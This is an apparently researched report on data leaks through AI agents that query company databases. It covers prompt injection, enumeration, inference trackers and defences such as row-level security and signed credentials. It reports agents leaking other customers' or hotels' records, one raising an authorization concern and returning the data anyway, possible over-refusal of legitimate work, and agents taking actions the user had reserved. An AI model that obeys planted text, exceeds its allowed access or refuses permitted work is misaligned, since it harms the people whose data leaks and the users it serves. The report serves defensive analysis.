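Planted text can also arrive in an image. Trend Micro tested an agent that reads customers' passports for the kind of identity checks banks must do. Text hidden in the image of one passport led the agent to disclose other customers' records. Park used 13 leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek.

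Park writes in one place that the attack worked across all 13 models, and in another that it had full or partial success against nearly every vendor. The second statement implies that the attack failed against at least one vendor's models. Either way, choosing a strong current model wasn't a dependable defence.

An employee does not always have to ask about the attacker's own record. Park's earlier study, *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part IV*, examined vector stores, which hold a numerical representation of each text so that software can find texts with similar meanings. An attacker stores an entry with a title that resembles a common question. The system may then retrieve that entry for anyone who asks something similar, and the planted text reaches the model along with the answer. One entry could affect many employees who have never heard of the attacker.

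For that study Park built a test agent named Pandora on Chinook, a sample database. Two of the results are only partly relevant to record leaks. In one, planted text in a customer's record made the agent email a phishing message to staff. The agent disclosed no records, although an agent that can email addresses an attacker chooses could clearly leak records that way. In the other, a logged-in user used direct prompt injection to obtain employees' records that the prompt had placed off limits, convincing the model that the records were his own.

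### Demonstrations and real thefts

All of these leaks took place in tests. In SalesBleed, 三村 found no known use by real attackers in the public material, and no entry in CVE, the standard public catalogue of software flaws. The OECD's AI-written entry on Capsule Security's findings probably counts the researchers' demonstrations when it describes the flaws as exploited in practice, because its summary mentions only researchers discovering them.

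One successful test is enough to show that Trusted URLs, as it stood in the summer of 2026, did not reliably keep data from reaching outsiders, and SalesBleed provides one. The tests can't show how often such an attack works, because the published accounts describe successes without giving the number of tries. Researchers also have little reason to publish failed attacks, and Noma, Zenity, AppOmni and Trend Micro all sell protection against the problem they describe.

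The testers also had advantages over a real outsider. General Analysis built its own database and knew which table held the tokens, and Costello knew the number of the confidential ticket. A stranger would have to guess these details or describe the data and hope that the agent found it. That isn't a large obstacle when the target is something every sales database contains, such as email addresses.

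The lack of known thefts is only weak evidence that none have happened. Park warns that the logs would show an agent doing routine work with its own credentials, whereas Pomerium says that a query for the token table by an agent reading tickets would look suspicious. But it would look suspicious only to someone who compared the query with the task the employee had set, and an ordinary log may not record that task. The employee may not notice a leak either. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) tested one small model reading web pages and found that checks on the agent's visible answers missed 95% of successful leaks.

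Real attackers plant instructions for agents. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments. Those attackers wanted money, not customer records, but an attacker can submit text through a public form as easily as publish it on a website.

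## How can answers that are each permitted add up to a leak?

A person can also collect records without misleading an agent, by asking many questions that the system will answer. In an enumeration attack, someone collects records one at a time by trying many identifiers, such as file numbers. In an inference attack, someone deduces a withheld fact from answers that are each permitted.

Enumeration works when software lacks an object-level check, which tests whether the caller may see the requested record. Quarkslab's medical assistant lacked one, so a patient who could get file 4,813 by asking for it could have retrieved the clinic's other files in order. The clinic's rules forbade those answers, but the software didn't enforce the rules. Inference is harder to prevent because the rules allow each answer.

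### The database behind McDonald's hiring chatbot

Job applicants at most McDonald's restaurants chat with Olivia, a bot made by Paradox.ai. In June 2025 the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry found that they could read other applicants' details. Their account, ian.sh's *Would you like an IDOR with that?*, describes two faults. First, a test account on the restaurant owners' side of the system still had a trivial default password. Second, an internal interface they could reach from that account returned any applicant's record when given its number, without checking whether the account was allowed to see it. The record numbers ran in sequence.

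This was an insecure direct object reference, the same kind of fault that *ACaM* reported in an AI agent, but it was in an ordinary web interface that restaurant staff used to read conversations, not in the language side of the product. Carroll and Curry tried prompt injection on Olivia without success, apparently because the bot could only give preset replies. An agent that used the same interface as a tool would have had the same fault, whatever its model.

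The researchers and Paradox disagree about how much was exposed. ian.sh says the personal data of more than 64 million applicants was, a figure that matches the record number of the researchers' own test application. Paradox's *Responsible Security Update* (2025) says that the records were chat interactions, not job applications, and that most contained no candidate's personal data. If that is right, fewer than 32 million records contained personal data. The researchers downloaded only seven records, too few to settle the question, and five of them included names, email addresses and phone numbers.

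Paradox also says only the researchers saw any candidate's information, and that nobody else had logged in to the test account since 2019. But according to ian.sh, anyone with an account on the hiring platform and access to an inbox could have exploited the missing check. Paradox doesn't explain how it ruled out misuse from those other accounts. Communications of the ACM reports that McDonald's called the effect limited because the researchers viewed only five people's records, but that number reflects how many records the researchers chose to view more than how many were exposed.

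Paradox disabled the test account within two hours of the report and says it repaired the interface within a few hours. It admits its earlier penetration tests missed the flaw. Such flaws are easy to miss because the response to an unauthorized request looks normal, so a tester must know who should see the record to notice the problem.

### Result counts in ServiceNow

The 2025 flaw in ServiceNow's platform, which was separate from the weakness AppOmni found in its agents, also lay in ordinary web pages. *Count(er) Strike* (2025), by Varonis, the data-security company that found the flaw, traces it to how ServiceNow applied its access rules. A rule can have four conditions, which concern the user's role, security attributes, the data in the record and a custom script. A user who failed the role or attribute condition got a blank page. A user who met those but failed the data or script condition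 got a page that left out the records but still showed how many there were.

Users could also filter the list, and the count changed to match, so someone who couldn't open a single record could still learn whether any hidden record had a particular property. Each count gives a yes-or-no answer, and 20 such answers are enough to distinguish about a million possible values. Running these queries by hand would be tedious, but a script could automate them.

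The restriction on viewing records worked, but the count shown in their place leaked information about them. *CVE-2025-3648*, the flaw's entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes it as allowing users to infer data. An attacker needed only an account with few privileges, and some companies, including several in the Fortune 500, let strangers register for one. Varonis says the flaw could have affected every ServiceNow customer, but it knows of no attack before the patch.

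Varonis reported the flaw in February 2024, and ServiceNow issued a security update in May 2025. ServiceNow gave customers several new controls. One limits who may use range filters, such as "greater than" or "starts with". Another removes hidden rows before the count and drops the notice that rows are missing. A third lets administrators write rules that a user must satisfy even if other rules would grant access, whereas previously passing any one rule was enough.

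These controls take work because each company has to review its own tables. ServiceNow also planned to block range filters by default, so administrators would have to make exceptions for employees who need them, such as those who search for invoices above a certain amount. Exact-match filters can still leak information when a field has only a few possible values, as blood type does, because a count of matches can confirm a guess. Varonis describes these filters as safe because they can't be widened to return other records. Removing hidden rows from the count is therefore a more complete fix.

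### Ten salaries and one subtraction

Suppose a company's HR agent may report average salaries but not anyone's individual salary. An employee asks about a team of ten and learns that the average is 50,000. She then asks about the nine who were there before the newest member joined, and their average is 48,000. The newest member therefore earns

10 × 50,000 − 9 × 48,000 = 500,000 − 432,000 = 68,000.

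Answers that each follow the rules can reveal confidential information when combined. *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* (Denning and Schlorer, 1983) gives the example of a university department with one female professor. Anyone who knows the total salary of all the professors and the total for the men can subtract to get hers. A department might have good reasons to publish both totals.

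Researchers studied this problem first in census data and then in databases with several kinds of users. In a hospital, for example, doctors may open patients' files while administrators see only statistics. *Computer Security and Statistical Databases*, a textbook chapter from InformIT, calls this kind of system an ordinary database with statistical access. Many companies that connect an agent to their records have this kind of database.

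The obvious precaution is a minimum group size, k. If the company refuses averages for fewer than five people, nobody can get the average for one. The company also needs a maximum, because someone who knows the total for all employees could ask about everyone except one person and subtract. In a company of n people, the system therefore answers only about groups of between k and n − k people. With 200 employees and k = 5, both questions about the team of ten are still allowed.

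### The tracker

Denning, Denning and Schwartz (1979), in *The Tracker*, proved that such limits almost never work. Their method uses a group T, called a general tracker, whose size is between 2k and n − 2k. Let q be a count or a total, and let C be a group too small to ask about. Then

q(C) = q(C or T) + q(C or not T) − q(T) − q(not T).

The two groups to the left of the minus signs together include the members of C twice and everyone else once, so subtracting everyone leaves C. The size of T ensures that all four groups are large enough and small enough for the system to answer.

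Their example is a college with 12 employees, where k = 2 and Dodd is the only woman among the computer science professors. The men serve as the tracker:

| Group | People | Total salaries |
|---|---|---|
| Men, plus any female computer science professor | 8 | $119,000 |
| Women, plus any female computer science professor | 5 | $90,000 |
| Men | 7 | $104,000 |
| Women | 5 | $90,000 |

The headcounts give 8 + 5 − 7 − 5 = 1, which confirms that Dodd is the only person who fits. The salaries give 119,000 + 90,000 − 104,000 − 90,000, so she earns $15,000. The same tracker works for everyone else in the database, even if the asker knows nothing about them beforehand.

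Raising the minimum group size doesn't help much. If the clinic with 10,000 patients refused to answer about groups smaller than 100, any group of 200 to 9,800 patients, such as its female patients, could be a tracker. To rule out general trackers, the clinic would have to refuse any group smaller than 2,501, which would exclude most of the statistics an administrator might want. Even then, a variant that uses a pair of groups works until the minimum passes a third of the database. Denning and colleagues concluded that severe limits can ruin a database for statistics without making it secure.

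A general tracker must exist if the database has at least 4k records and at least 2k + 1 distinguishable kinds of people. Most useful databases easily meet that condition. In one medical database, ten characteristics were enough to tell 98% of the records apart.

The result assumes exact answers and an asker who can define groups freely. Text-to-SQL gives more people that freedom by letting them combine any conditions they can put into words. Denning and Schlorer point out that, paradoxically, a system that accepts only simple combinations of conditions can safely release more statistics, and more accurate ones, than a system that accepts any combination. Honest users may therefore learn more from a fixed menu of reports than from an agent that has to be guarded against every possible question.

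### Why role and row rules miss inference

Role-based access control checks whether the asker's role has the permissions a query needs, but it doesn't consider what the asker has already learned. In *Secure Databases* (1979), Dobkin, Jones and Lipton observed that even sophisticated access controls keep no history of the information already given out, and concluded that they were the wrong tool for preventing permitted answers from adding up to a leak.

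Row-level security can prevent the salary subtraction only by also withholding the real team average. If the rule hides colleagues' rows from every query the employee makes, the "team average" she gets is her own salary. If the company lets her see averages that include hidden rows, the rule no longer limits what those averages reveal.

An inference attack also doesn't fit Gallo's definition of a confused deputy, which requires the deputy to do something the user has no right to cause. The employee is allowed to have the agent compute each average. The company wants to forbid the conclusion the employee draws from those averages, but no single operation corresponds to that conclusion.

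Fei and colleagues excluded inference from their role-based benchmark. Their example is a user who isn't allowed to see salaries but can work them out from hourly wages and hours worked. The column rules from Miyamoto and colleagues apply to one query at a time, so they would allow both questions about the team of ten.

A language model could also make the deduction itself. If an employee asks about a colleague's pay, an agent that isn't allowed to read the salary column could work out the figure from two averages, one that includes the colleague and one that doesn't, even if the employee hadn't thought of doing this.

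### Can a model notice that a conversation is adding up?

SecureSQL, an early benchmark from 2024, tests whether a model can judge when an answer would break written rules about what each database must keep private. Its 932 cases cover 34 subject areas and are built from the Spider and BIRD collections. They include direct requests, inference, and attacks that draw on outside knowledge, but each is a single exchange.

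*SAFENLIDB* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes ShieldSQL, a test of 540 conversations. In some, a series of harmless-looking questions reveals a protected fact, while others look similar but are safe. The model receives the database schema, the privacy rules, the earlier questions with their queries, and the latest question.

SafeNLIDB itself is a method for training small models to do this. A larger model invents conversations and writes out reasoning about both the privacy risk and the SQL. The small model first learns from those examples, then from pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives the percentage of correct safe-or-unsafe judgements, for which tossing a coin would score 50:

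| Model | SecureSQL | ShieldSQL |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 54.9 | 52.4 |
| Llama 3 8B with SafeNLIDB training | 64.4 | 84.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 52.2 | 69.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B with SafeNLIDB training | 63.1 | 81.9 |
| GPT-4o | 60.2 | 79.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 61.6 | 79.4 |

GPT-4o scored higher on ShieldSQL overall than on the unsafe conversations alone. The scores by category imply that 292 of the 540 conversations were unsafe and that GPT-4o caught 202 of them, or 69%. It caught 23 of the 25 "complement queries" but only 15 of the 30 cases of "aggregation inference", in which totals or averages reveal a fact.

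The training clearly helped, but the ShieldSQL results probably overstate the gain. Liu and colleagues used the same automated process to produce the test and the training conversations, so the models had been trained on similar material. On SecureSQL, which is older than that process, the better of the trained models beat DeepSeek-V3 by less than three percentage points. A fixed-rule program that analysed the structure of the correct query did worse still, judging only 37.1% of the SecureSQL cases correctly.

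Most of the methods also became less accurate as conversations grew longer. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well reason better about a long series of questions. But even a better model would depend on the history it receives, which in SafeNLIDB is one conversation. It couldn't connect an average reported on Monday with another from a new chat on Thursday, or with one that a colleague obtained.

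### Inferring a hidden schema

A user can also infer how a database is organised. Table and column names can be sensitive even though they aren't records, and they help an attacker choose what to ask for next. In *Unmasking Database Vulnerabilities*, Klisura and Rios (2024) studied text-to-SQL tools that show users the generated query, as tools for analysts often do. They sent each tool a set of inputs without knowing anything about its database. They then had GPT-4 use the replies to propose further questions and reconstruct the schema.

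They scored the reconstructed names with F1, on which 1 again means no mistakes. A column counted only if the attack put it in the correct table. These are the results when the tool under attack was also GPT-4:

| | Spider tables | Spider columns | BIRD tables | BIRD columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.973 | 0.857 | 0.942 | 0.352 |
| Told not to reveal the schema | 0.772 | 0.515 | 0.680 | 0.234 |

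The score for BIRD's columns was low partly because the attack used few initial inputs. When Klisura and Rios raised the number from 50 to 300, the score without protection rose from 0.352 to 0.601.

The protective instruction also told the model to reject nonsense. When an attack used only meaningless strings of characters, the instruction cut the score for recovering Spider's table names from 0.652 to 0.014. It was much less effective against sensible questions, probably because a correct SQL query has to name real tables, which reveals part of the schema if the tool shows the query.

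The databases averaged five to seven tables, while a company may have hundreds. Klisura and Rios recommend giving the model only the parts of the schema that the person asking is allowed to use. The model then can't copy a hidden name from its prompt, but it may guess one, as GPT-5-mini seems to have done when Fei and colleagues hid columns from it. A model fine-tuned on the company's database may also have learned the names in training.

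### Stopping enumeration

An object-level check stops enumeration wherever developers apply it. On every request, the software has to look up who may see the record, which is easy for one patient and her own file. Finding every route to the data is harder. The interface that exposed McDonald's applicants was internal, and developers may assume that only their own web pages will call such an interface. An agent's tools often call internal interfaces too.

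BeyondMachines, a security news site, also advises against identifiers that count upwards. A standard random identifier has about 5 × 10³⁶ possible values, so in a database of 64 million records, a guess would match a real one about once in 10²⁹ tries. But identifiers appear in links, logs and messages, and anyone who obtains one can use it if there is no other check. Random identifiers offer even less protection when an agent can search by name or write its own SQL, because the agent can look up the identifier for the asker.

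Rate limits slow down collection but don't control who may see which records. At one record per second, one account would need about two years to copy 64 million records, and 100 accounts would need about a week. A limit has to be high enough for an employee who opens hundreds of files on a busy day, and it doesn't protect a person whose record is the only one an attacker wants. For an agent, the limit should apply to the records its tools return rather than the messages a user sends, because one message can set off many tool calls.

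Rate limits are almost useless against inference because it can take so few queries. The salary subtraction takes two, and Denning and colleagues show that an attacker with a general tracker needs at most six to get a forbidden statistic.

### Auditing and noise

Query auditing takes earlier answers into account, which access controls do not. Before the system answers a query, it checks whether the new answer combined with earlier ones would reveal a protected value. A simple version refuses any query whose group shares more than a few people with an earlier group. This version stops trackers, but Denning and Schlorer considered it of no practical interest. It also stops an analyst who has asked for the total of all salaries from asking for the men's total.

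They describe a more precise method, by Chin and Ozsoyoglu, for queries that ask for sums. It writes each query as a row of ones and zeros, with a one for each person included. For the team of ten, the two rows are

1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1
1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 0

Subtracting the lower row from the upper leaves a single 1, in the newest member's column. The auditor refuses any query that would make such a row possible. It therefore refuses only queries that would reveal an exact value, so someone can still learn that a salary lies between 67,000 and 69,000. The work per query grows with the square of the number of people. It takes on the order of 100 million steps for 10,000 patients, which a modern computer can manage, and about 4 × 10¹⁵ for 64 million applicants.

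Designers of an auditing system must also decide whose history it checks. If the system keeps a separate history for each employee, two employees can ask one question each and compare answers. If it keeps one history for the whole company, a harmless question from one department can permanently block another department's report.

The alternative is to add noise, which makes the answers slightly wrong. *Optimal Disclosure Limitation Strategy in Statistical Databases* treats noise as a deterrent to tracker attacks and presents the administrator's task as allowing as much legitimate use as possible while keeping the risk of disclosure acceptable. If the noise changes with each reply, someone can ask the same question many times and average the replies to get close to the true answer. A system can prevent this by always giving the same reply to the same question, but Denning and Schlorer explain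 that it can't efficiently recognise every equivalent way of describing a group. An interface that accepts ordinary language gives people even more ways to rephrase a question.

Differential privacy deals with repetition by limiting what all the answers together can reveal. Suppose D and D′ are two versions of a database that differ in one person's record. A method M of producing noisy answers is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible outputs,

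Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

A small ε means that nobody's record changes the likely answers much. This guarantee doesn't depend on how clever the asker is or what she already knows. But the ε values of successive answers add up, so each answer weakens the protection. The company therefore sets a total budget for ε, and once that is used up, it has to stop answering or accept weaker protection. An agent that runs several queries to answer one question would use up the budget quickly.

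How much accuracy is lost depends on the size of the group. Suppose salaries range from 0 to 200,000 and the company uses the standard noise for ε = 1. The reported average for a team of ten would have a mean error of about 20,000, which protects the newest member but makes the figure useless. For 10,000 employees, the mean error would be only 20. Liu and colleagues note that differential privacy makes text-to-SQL less accurate. For small teams this is unavoidable, because an accurate average of ten salaries reveals a lot about each one.

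Noise is also unsuitable when someone needs an exact record. The clinic's patient wants her blood test result, and the doctor needs the right dose. A company can give its agent one tool that returns exact records after an object-level check and another that returns only noisy statistics. This works only if people limited to statistics can't get exact records through the agent.

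## What changes when the database, not the agent, decides what may be read?

Where the clinic checks people's permissions largely determines whether they can use an agent to get records they couldn't get directly. The clinic could put its rules in the model's prompt, in each tool or in the database.

### Three arrangements at the clinic

In the weakest arrangement, the assistant connects through a service account that can read all 10,000 files, and the prompt specifies what each user may see. *Data Agents Under Attack* (2026) explains that the database then can't identify the user behind a query, so it can't apply per-user rules. The rules in the prompt can also lose their effect during a long session, as query results fill the model's limited context and displace the policy. The agent may then return tax records it refused to show at the start.

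In the next arrangement, the model supplies a file number, and the tool checks whether the logged-in user may open that file. Quarkslab fixed its medical assistant this way.

The strongest arrangement uses a signed credential. When the patient logs in, the clinic's login service issues a token, a short piece of data containing her patient number, an expiry time and a digital signature. Only the login service holds the private key that makes valid signatures, so a token with an altered patient number fails verification. Ordinary software attaches the token to each tool call, and the model never handles it. Software between the agent and the database verifies the signature and passes her patient number, 4,812, to the database, which filters every query by it.

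Suppose an attacker fully controls what the model outputs. The table gives the largest number of files the agent could then read in one session:

| Arrangement | Patient's session | Doctor's session |
|---|---|---|
| Broad account, rules in the prompt | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Tool that validates a file number | 1 | 10,000 |
| Signed credential covering everything the asker may read | 1 | 10,000 |
| Signed credential covering only the patient the doctor is seeing | 1 | 1 |

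Validating a number and filtering in the database impose the same limits, so moving the check into the database doesn't by itself protect the doctor's session from the referral letter. It does make developers less likely to leave the check out. If the clinic has 40 tools, validating the number protects the files only if all 40 do it. A database filter also covers text-to-SQL, because it applies to every query.

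For the last row of the table, the appointment system could supply the identity of the patient the doctor is seeing, or the application could take it from whichever file she has open.

### Row rules and restricted views

*Row Security Policies*, part of the official documentation for the PostgreSQL database, describes row-level security (RLS), in which the owner of a table writes a policy containing a condition such as "the manager named in this row is the current user". The database tests each row against that condition before it applies anything from the user's query, except functions guaranteed not to leak information. If the owner turns on RLS but writes no policy, ordinary users see no rows.

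These rules do not apply to superusers, roles with a special bypass attribute or, normally, the table's owner. If a small team connected its agent through the account that created the tables, the rules would therefore have no effect on the agent, much like those at Supabase. PostgreSQL has a setting that applies the rules to the owner too.

Policies can also permit more than intended. By default, PostgreSQL shows a row if any one policy allows it. If one policy lets nurses see their own patients and an old one lets all staff see this week's appointments, nurses can see both sets of records. To make a condition apply in every case, an administrator has to mark its policy as restrictive.

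Even correct policies leave a small gap, because the checks that keep data consistent bypass row-level security. For example, if no two patients may have the same insurance number, an attempt to add a duplicate fails, which reveals that a hidden patient has that number. An agent with read-only access can't make such an attempt.

In PostgreSQL's simplest examples, the condition refers to the database login. That works for a company with 50 analysts, but the clinic would need 10,000 logins. Google Cloud's *Parameterized secure views overview* describes how to use one login for everybody. A view is a stored query that people can read as if it were a table. In Google's example, an airline customer asks where her bag is. The view contains only rows that match a customer number, which the application supplies after she logs in. The shared login can read the view but not the table underneath, so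 the limit holds however she phrases the question.

The view applies whatever customer number it receives, so a model that can set the number could still select the wrong customer. Google's *alloydb-ai-nl Tool*, which documents a tool for turning questions into SQL, strongly recommends supplying the number through parameters hidden from the model.

Oracle sells a similar feature called Deep Data Security, which limits access to rows, columns and individual cells according to the requester's identity. It also lets trusted code temporarily raise a user's privileges for a specific operation. The clinic could use this to count free appointments without showing the patient other people's bookings. But the counting code then becomes a deputy in Hardy's sense, and whoever writes it must make sure it returns only the count. The Google and Oracle pages are product documentation and report no tests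 of how well the features resist attack.

*Compliance in Databases* (2026) compares row-level security (RLS) with views. With RLS, people write queries as usual and the database invisibly adds the access condition. With a view, they have to query the view instead of the table, but the rule is in a stored query that an auditor can easily find and read.

Either method can make an agent's answers misleading. If a nurse may see only her own patients and asks how many people at the clinic have diabetes, the database counts only hers, and the agent may report that number as the clinic's total. PostgreSQL's documentation warns that backups could silently omit rows in a similar way, and PostgreSQL has a setting that produces an error whenever a policy would remove rows from a result. An error may also be better than a wrong number when someone asks an agent for a total.

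### A hotel system without hotel numbers

Baig and colleagues designed their hotel system so that its limits hold even if an attacker controls everything the model outputs. The design has five rules:

1. No tool takes a hotel number. The reservations tool accepts a status, a start date and a maximum number of results.
2. The list of permitted hotels comes only from a signed token. A gateway discards any other statement of identity that arrives with the request.
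3. Software below the tools adds the hotel filter to every query.
4. The filter also covers every table that a query joins to the main one, and the software checks the user's role before it builds the query.
5. All results pass through one function that masks personal data.

The third rule addresses the risk that a developer forgets the filter. A server with 40 tools and 30 tables has up to 1,200 places where a developer could omit it, and each omission would leak data without producing an error.

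The fourth rule came from a problem in the hotels' own data. A query can filter reservations correctly and then look up each guest in an unfiltered customer table. In this system, a returning guest's booking at one hotel can point to a customer record that another hotel created. In the worst-affected pair of tables, 15.72% of rows linked to another hotel's record in this way, and every such record that Baig and colleagues inspected contained a name and a telephone number. Filtering both tables presumably prevents a hotel from seeing some of its own guests' details, because another hotel owns the record.

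Masking hides telephone numbers and email addresses and reduces dates of birth to the year. It leaves guests' names visible because a front-desk manager who asks about today's arrivals needs them. The masking function recognises personal data by the column's name, so it also hides a hotel's switchboard number but could miss a passport number typed into a column called "notes". In a random sample of 500 real records, it missed no telephone numbers or email addresses.

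The first rule has an exception when a task concerns one of several permitted hotels. The agent then selects the hotel with a separate tool that lists only those hotels, and the server checks the selection against the user's entitlement. This brings back the weakness of a validated identifier, because a misled agent can select hotel 9 when the manager is working in hotel 7.

The signed token also has to be correct. If an administrator puts a manager in the wrong group, the system will show her the wrong hotel's data. During development, Baig and colleagues found that their software read digits from other scripts as ordinary digits, so two group names that looked different to an administrator could grant access to the same hotel. They fixed this by accepting only the digits 0 to 9.

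### Database engine or application module?

The filter can sit in the database engine or in one module of the application that builds every query. Baig and colleagues developed both versions, and the difference shows most when something goes around the filter:

| | Database engine | Application module |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the database | A view or rule for each table | None |
| A developer forgets the filter | Impossible | The program stops with an error |
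| Code connects to the database without using the filter | The database refuses | The code can read every hotel's rows |
| Where they ran it | A local copy with the production schema | The live system |

In the engine version, the agent's account has no permission to read the underlying tables. In the module version, it can read all of them, and safety depends on all code going through the module. Baig and colleagues analysed their source code and found that every tool in that version did. If a developer later added a tool that connected directly to the database, the agent could use it to read any table.

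They run the weaker version because the stronger one requires changes to the production database, which need separate approval. Many companies probably face the same obstacle. The choice of database matters too. PostgreSQL and Microsoft's SQL Server have row-level security built in, but the hotel system runs on MySQL, which doesn't. On MySQL, enforcement in the database engine relies on views and on a session variable that the application's account could change.

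Both versions can also leak records through shared connections. Opening a database connection is slow, so applications often keep a pool of them open for reuse. If a connection still carries the last user's list of hotels, the next user will see those hotels' records, even though every query is correct and nothing in the log looks wrong. Baig and colleagues avoid this by opening a new connection for each request.

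### The 373 trials

To test the rule about hotel numbers, Baig and colleagues gave agents a hotel task under three arrangements. In the first, the tool accepted a hotel number and checked it against the user's entitlement. The second used the same tool but gave the agent a standing instruction never to retrieve another hotel's data. In the third, the tool didn't accept a hotel number and took the hotel from the session.

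The user had rights to three hotels and was working in one. Some trials included an ordinary-sounding business request for a comparison with another hotel. Others included a blatant injection, either written as an official directive or planted in a guest's note. A trial counted as a leak if the tool returned a row from another hotel. Baig and colleagues checked this in the server's log, so the result didn't depend on the agent's account of its actions.

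They ran 373 trials on eight model configurations. With a validated hotel number and no standing instruction, the leaks were:

| Model | Business request | Blatant injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 18 of 18 | 0 of 26 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 3 of 3 | 18 of 36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 of 3 | 27 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6, three versions | 0 of 15 | 0 of 30 |
| Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B | 2 of 2 | 1 of 4 |
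| Total | 26 of 41 | 46 of 132 |

The totals are 63% and 35%, but they depend heavily on how many trials each model had. On the business request, every configuration leaked either every time or never. A company that moved from one version of GPT to another could therefore go from never leaking to always leaking, or the reverse, without changing its own code. Resistance to one kind of attack also did not guarantee resistance to another. GPT-5.4 mini followed the official-looking directive in all 18 trials and the planted note in none of 18.

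Claude Opus 5 resisted every injection but supplied the other hotel's data whenever the request sounded like normal work. Some agents raised a concern about authorization and returned the data anyway. One asked the user to confirm her clearance in the same answer that gave the figures. The request is a hard case because the manager has rights to both hotels and may really want a comparison. The GPT-5.6 models that refused it may have been refusing legitimate work.

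With the standing instruction, the business request led to no leaks in 33 trials. Of those, 15 used GPT-5.6 models, which hadn't leaked without the instruction either, so the evidence that the instruction works comes from the 18 trials with Claude, which went from leaking every time to never leaking. That is a large effect, but 18 trials without a leak are still consistent with a leak rate of up to about 18%. Baig and colleagues didn't test the instruction on GPT-5.4 mini or Gemini, which were the most susceptible to blatant injections.

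With the hotel number removed, nothing leaked through the tool in the 56 trials that used the business request. Twelve of those trials still leaked outside it, because the test setup, unlike the full design, left the session's scope unprotected. Removing the number and signing the scope are therefore both necessary. In a separate check, the live server rejected all seven kinds of missing, altered or invalid credential that Baig and colleagues presented.

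Anyone can see from the definition of a tool with no hotel number parameter that it can't accept a hotel number, so establishing this doesn't take a large number of trials. But the result also relies on the session having been tied to one hotel before the agent started, and the live system's filter doesn't do that.

### What the filter costs

A database can quickly apply a filter for one hotel because it keeps an index, a sorted list that lets it jump straight to that hotel's rows. A manager with several hotels has a list of permitted hotel numbers, and the obvious ways to check each row against a protected list make the database go through the whole index instead.

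Baig and colleagues measured one such test on a large table with three permitted hotels, and it took a median of 5,781 milliseconds. When they had the database turn the list of permitted hotels into a small temporary table and look up each hotel in the index, it returned the same rows in 101 milliseconds, about 57 times faster. This fix works only if the hotel column has an index, and about a fifth of the tables they audited had no index on that column.

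The repair is part of the engine version, so the live system doesn't benefit from it. The application module writes the hotel numbers directly into each query, which is fast for short lists. But between 10 and 15 hotels, the database switches to a different search plan, and the median time jumps from about 1 second to 10. The engine version took 1.5 seconds at 20 hotels, so the safer version was also faster for managers with many hotels. Baig and colleagues think one more index would remove most of the module's delay, but they couldn't test this on their read-only copy.

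Opening a new connection for every request added another 638 milliseconds. This was measured over a remote private network, and an application in the same building as its database would lose much less time.

Query results can also be incomplete. In one busy table, more than three quarters of the rows had no hotel number, so the filter hid them from everyone. That is safe, but an agent asked for totals from that table could give badly wrong answers.

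The researchers evaluated a system they had built themselves, and they tested the full path from entitlement to database for only one real user. They do report several results that count against their design, including new measurements that led them to withdraw earlier claims about speed. Their timings come from one database and may not apply elsewhere, but the advice to remove the identifier and sign the scope doesn't depend on those timings.

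### Passing authority to another agent

A signed credential becomes harder to manage when one agent gives work to another. Suppose the doctor asks the clinic's assistant to prepare for her next appointment, and the assistant asks a laboratory agent for the patient's results. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) explains why both obvious ways to authorize the laboratory agent are unsatisfactory. Inheriting all of the doctor's permissions gives the agent far more authority than the job needs, while using only its own service account may give it too little to finish the job. If a company then gives that account broad access, the database again can't identify the user behind a request.

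The usual proposal is to issue a new credential at each handoff that still names the doctor but permits less. *Bounded Agents* (2026) writes the rule as

S(pᵢ) = S(pᵢ₋₁) ⊓ S_role(pᵢ),

where S(pᵢ) is the scope of the i-th principal in the chain and S_role(pᵢ) is the most that its role allows. The symbol ⊓ means the part the two scopes have in common. Ordinary software computes it, so an agent can't award itself more. The paper also sets ceilings for the whole chain, such as how many times agents may pass the work on and how sensitive the data may be. These ceilings can only go down along the way.

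At the clinic, the doctor may read everything in 10,000 patient files, and the laboratory agent's role lets it read any patient's test results. Both permissions cover the test results of all 10,000 patients. The rule therefore excludes diagnoses and addresses but doesn't limit the agent to the patient with the appointment. That requires narrowing the doctor's own access to that patient's file, number 4,812, before the chain begins.

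*Delegation Without Trust* tested a broker, a program that issues a new, narrow credential at each handoff and checks every tool call. In 2,000 simulated handoffs, a compromised second agent could reach an average of 1.5 out of 8,100 actions. When the first agent passed on its own broad credential instead, the second could reach all 8,100. Each check took about 2.6 millionths of a second, which is negligible compared with a model's response time.

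The drop to 1.5 mostly reflects how small the simulated tasks were, because the broker permits exactly what the task specifies. The test used no live model, and nobody had to translate a plain-language request into a list of permitted actions. Both researchers work for a company that sells a related product.

### Who decides how narrow the authority should be?

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MasDrift*, tested what happens to a user's limits when agents translate and pass on the work themselves. They wrote 600 office tasks in which the user asks for preparation but reserves certain actions. For example, an agent has to draft a referral letter without sending it, although it can see the tool that faxes letters. None of the tasks involved an attacker.

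A single agent took a reserved action in 0.4% of tasks, averaged over five models. When a supervising agent divided the work among others, the rate was 11.7%, rising from 2.7% with one level of supervision to 19.8% with three. Sensitive information reached people who weren't supposed to have it in about 13% of tasks with three levels, compared with 2.6% with one. Companies still have a reason to use the hierarchies, which finished 97% of tasks, against about 85% for a single agent.

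More than 70% of the user limits that were lost disappeared at the first handoff, when the supervising agent restated the task. Whether that led to harm depended on the agent that received the restated task. Supervised teams took reserved actions in 1.0% of tasks when every agent was GPT-5.6 Sol, and in 9.4% when every agent was the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano. The rate was 24.9% when Sol supervised Nano workers, as Sol often left out the user's limits and Nano acted on what it was told.

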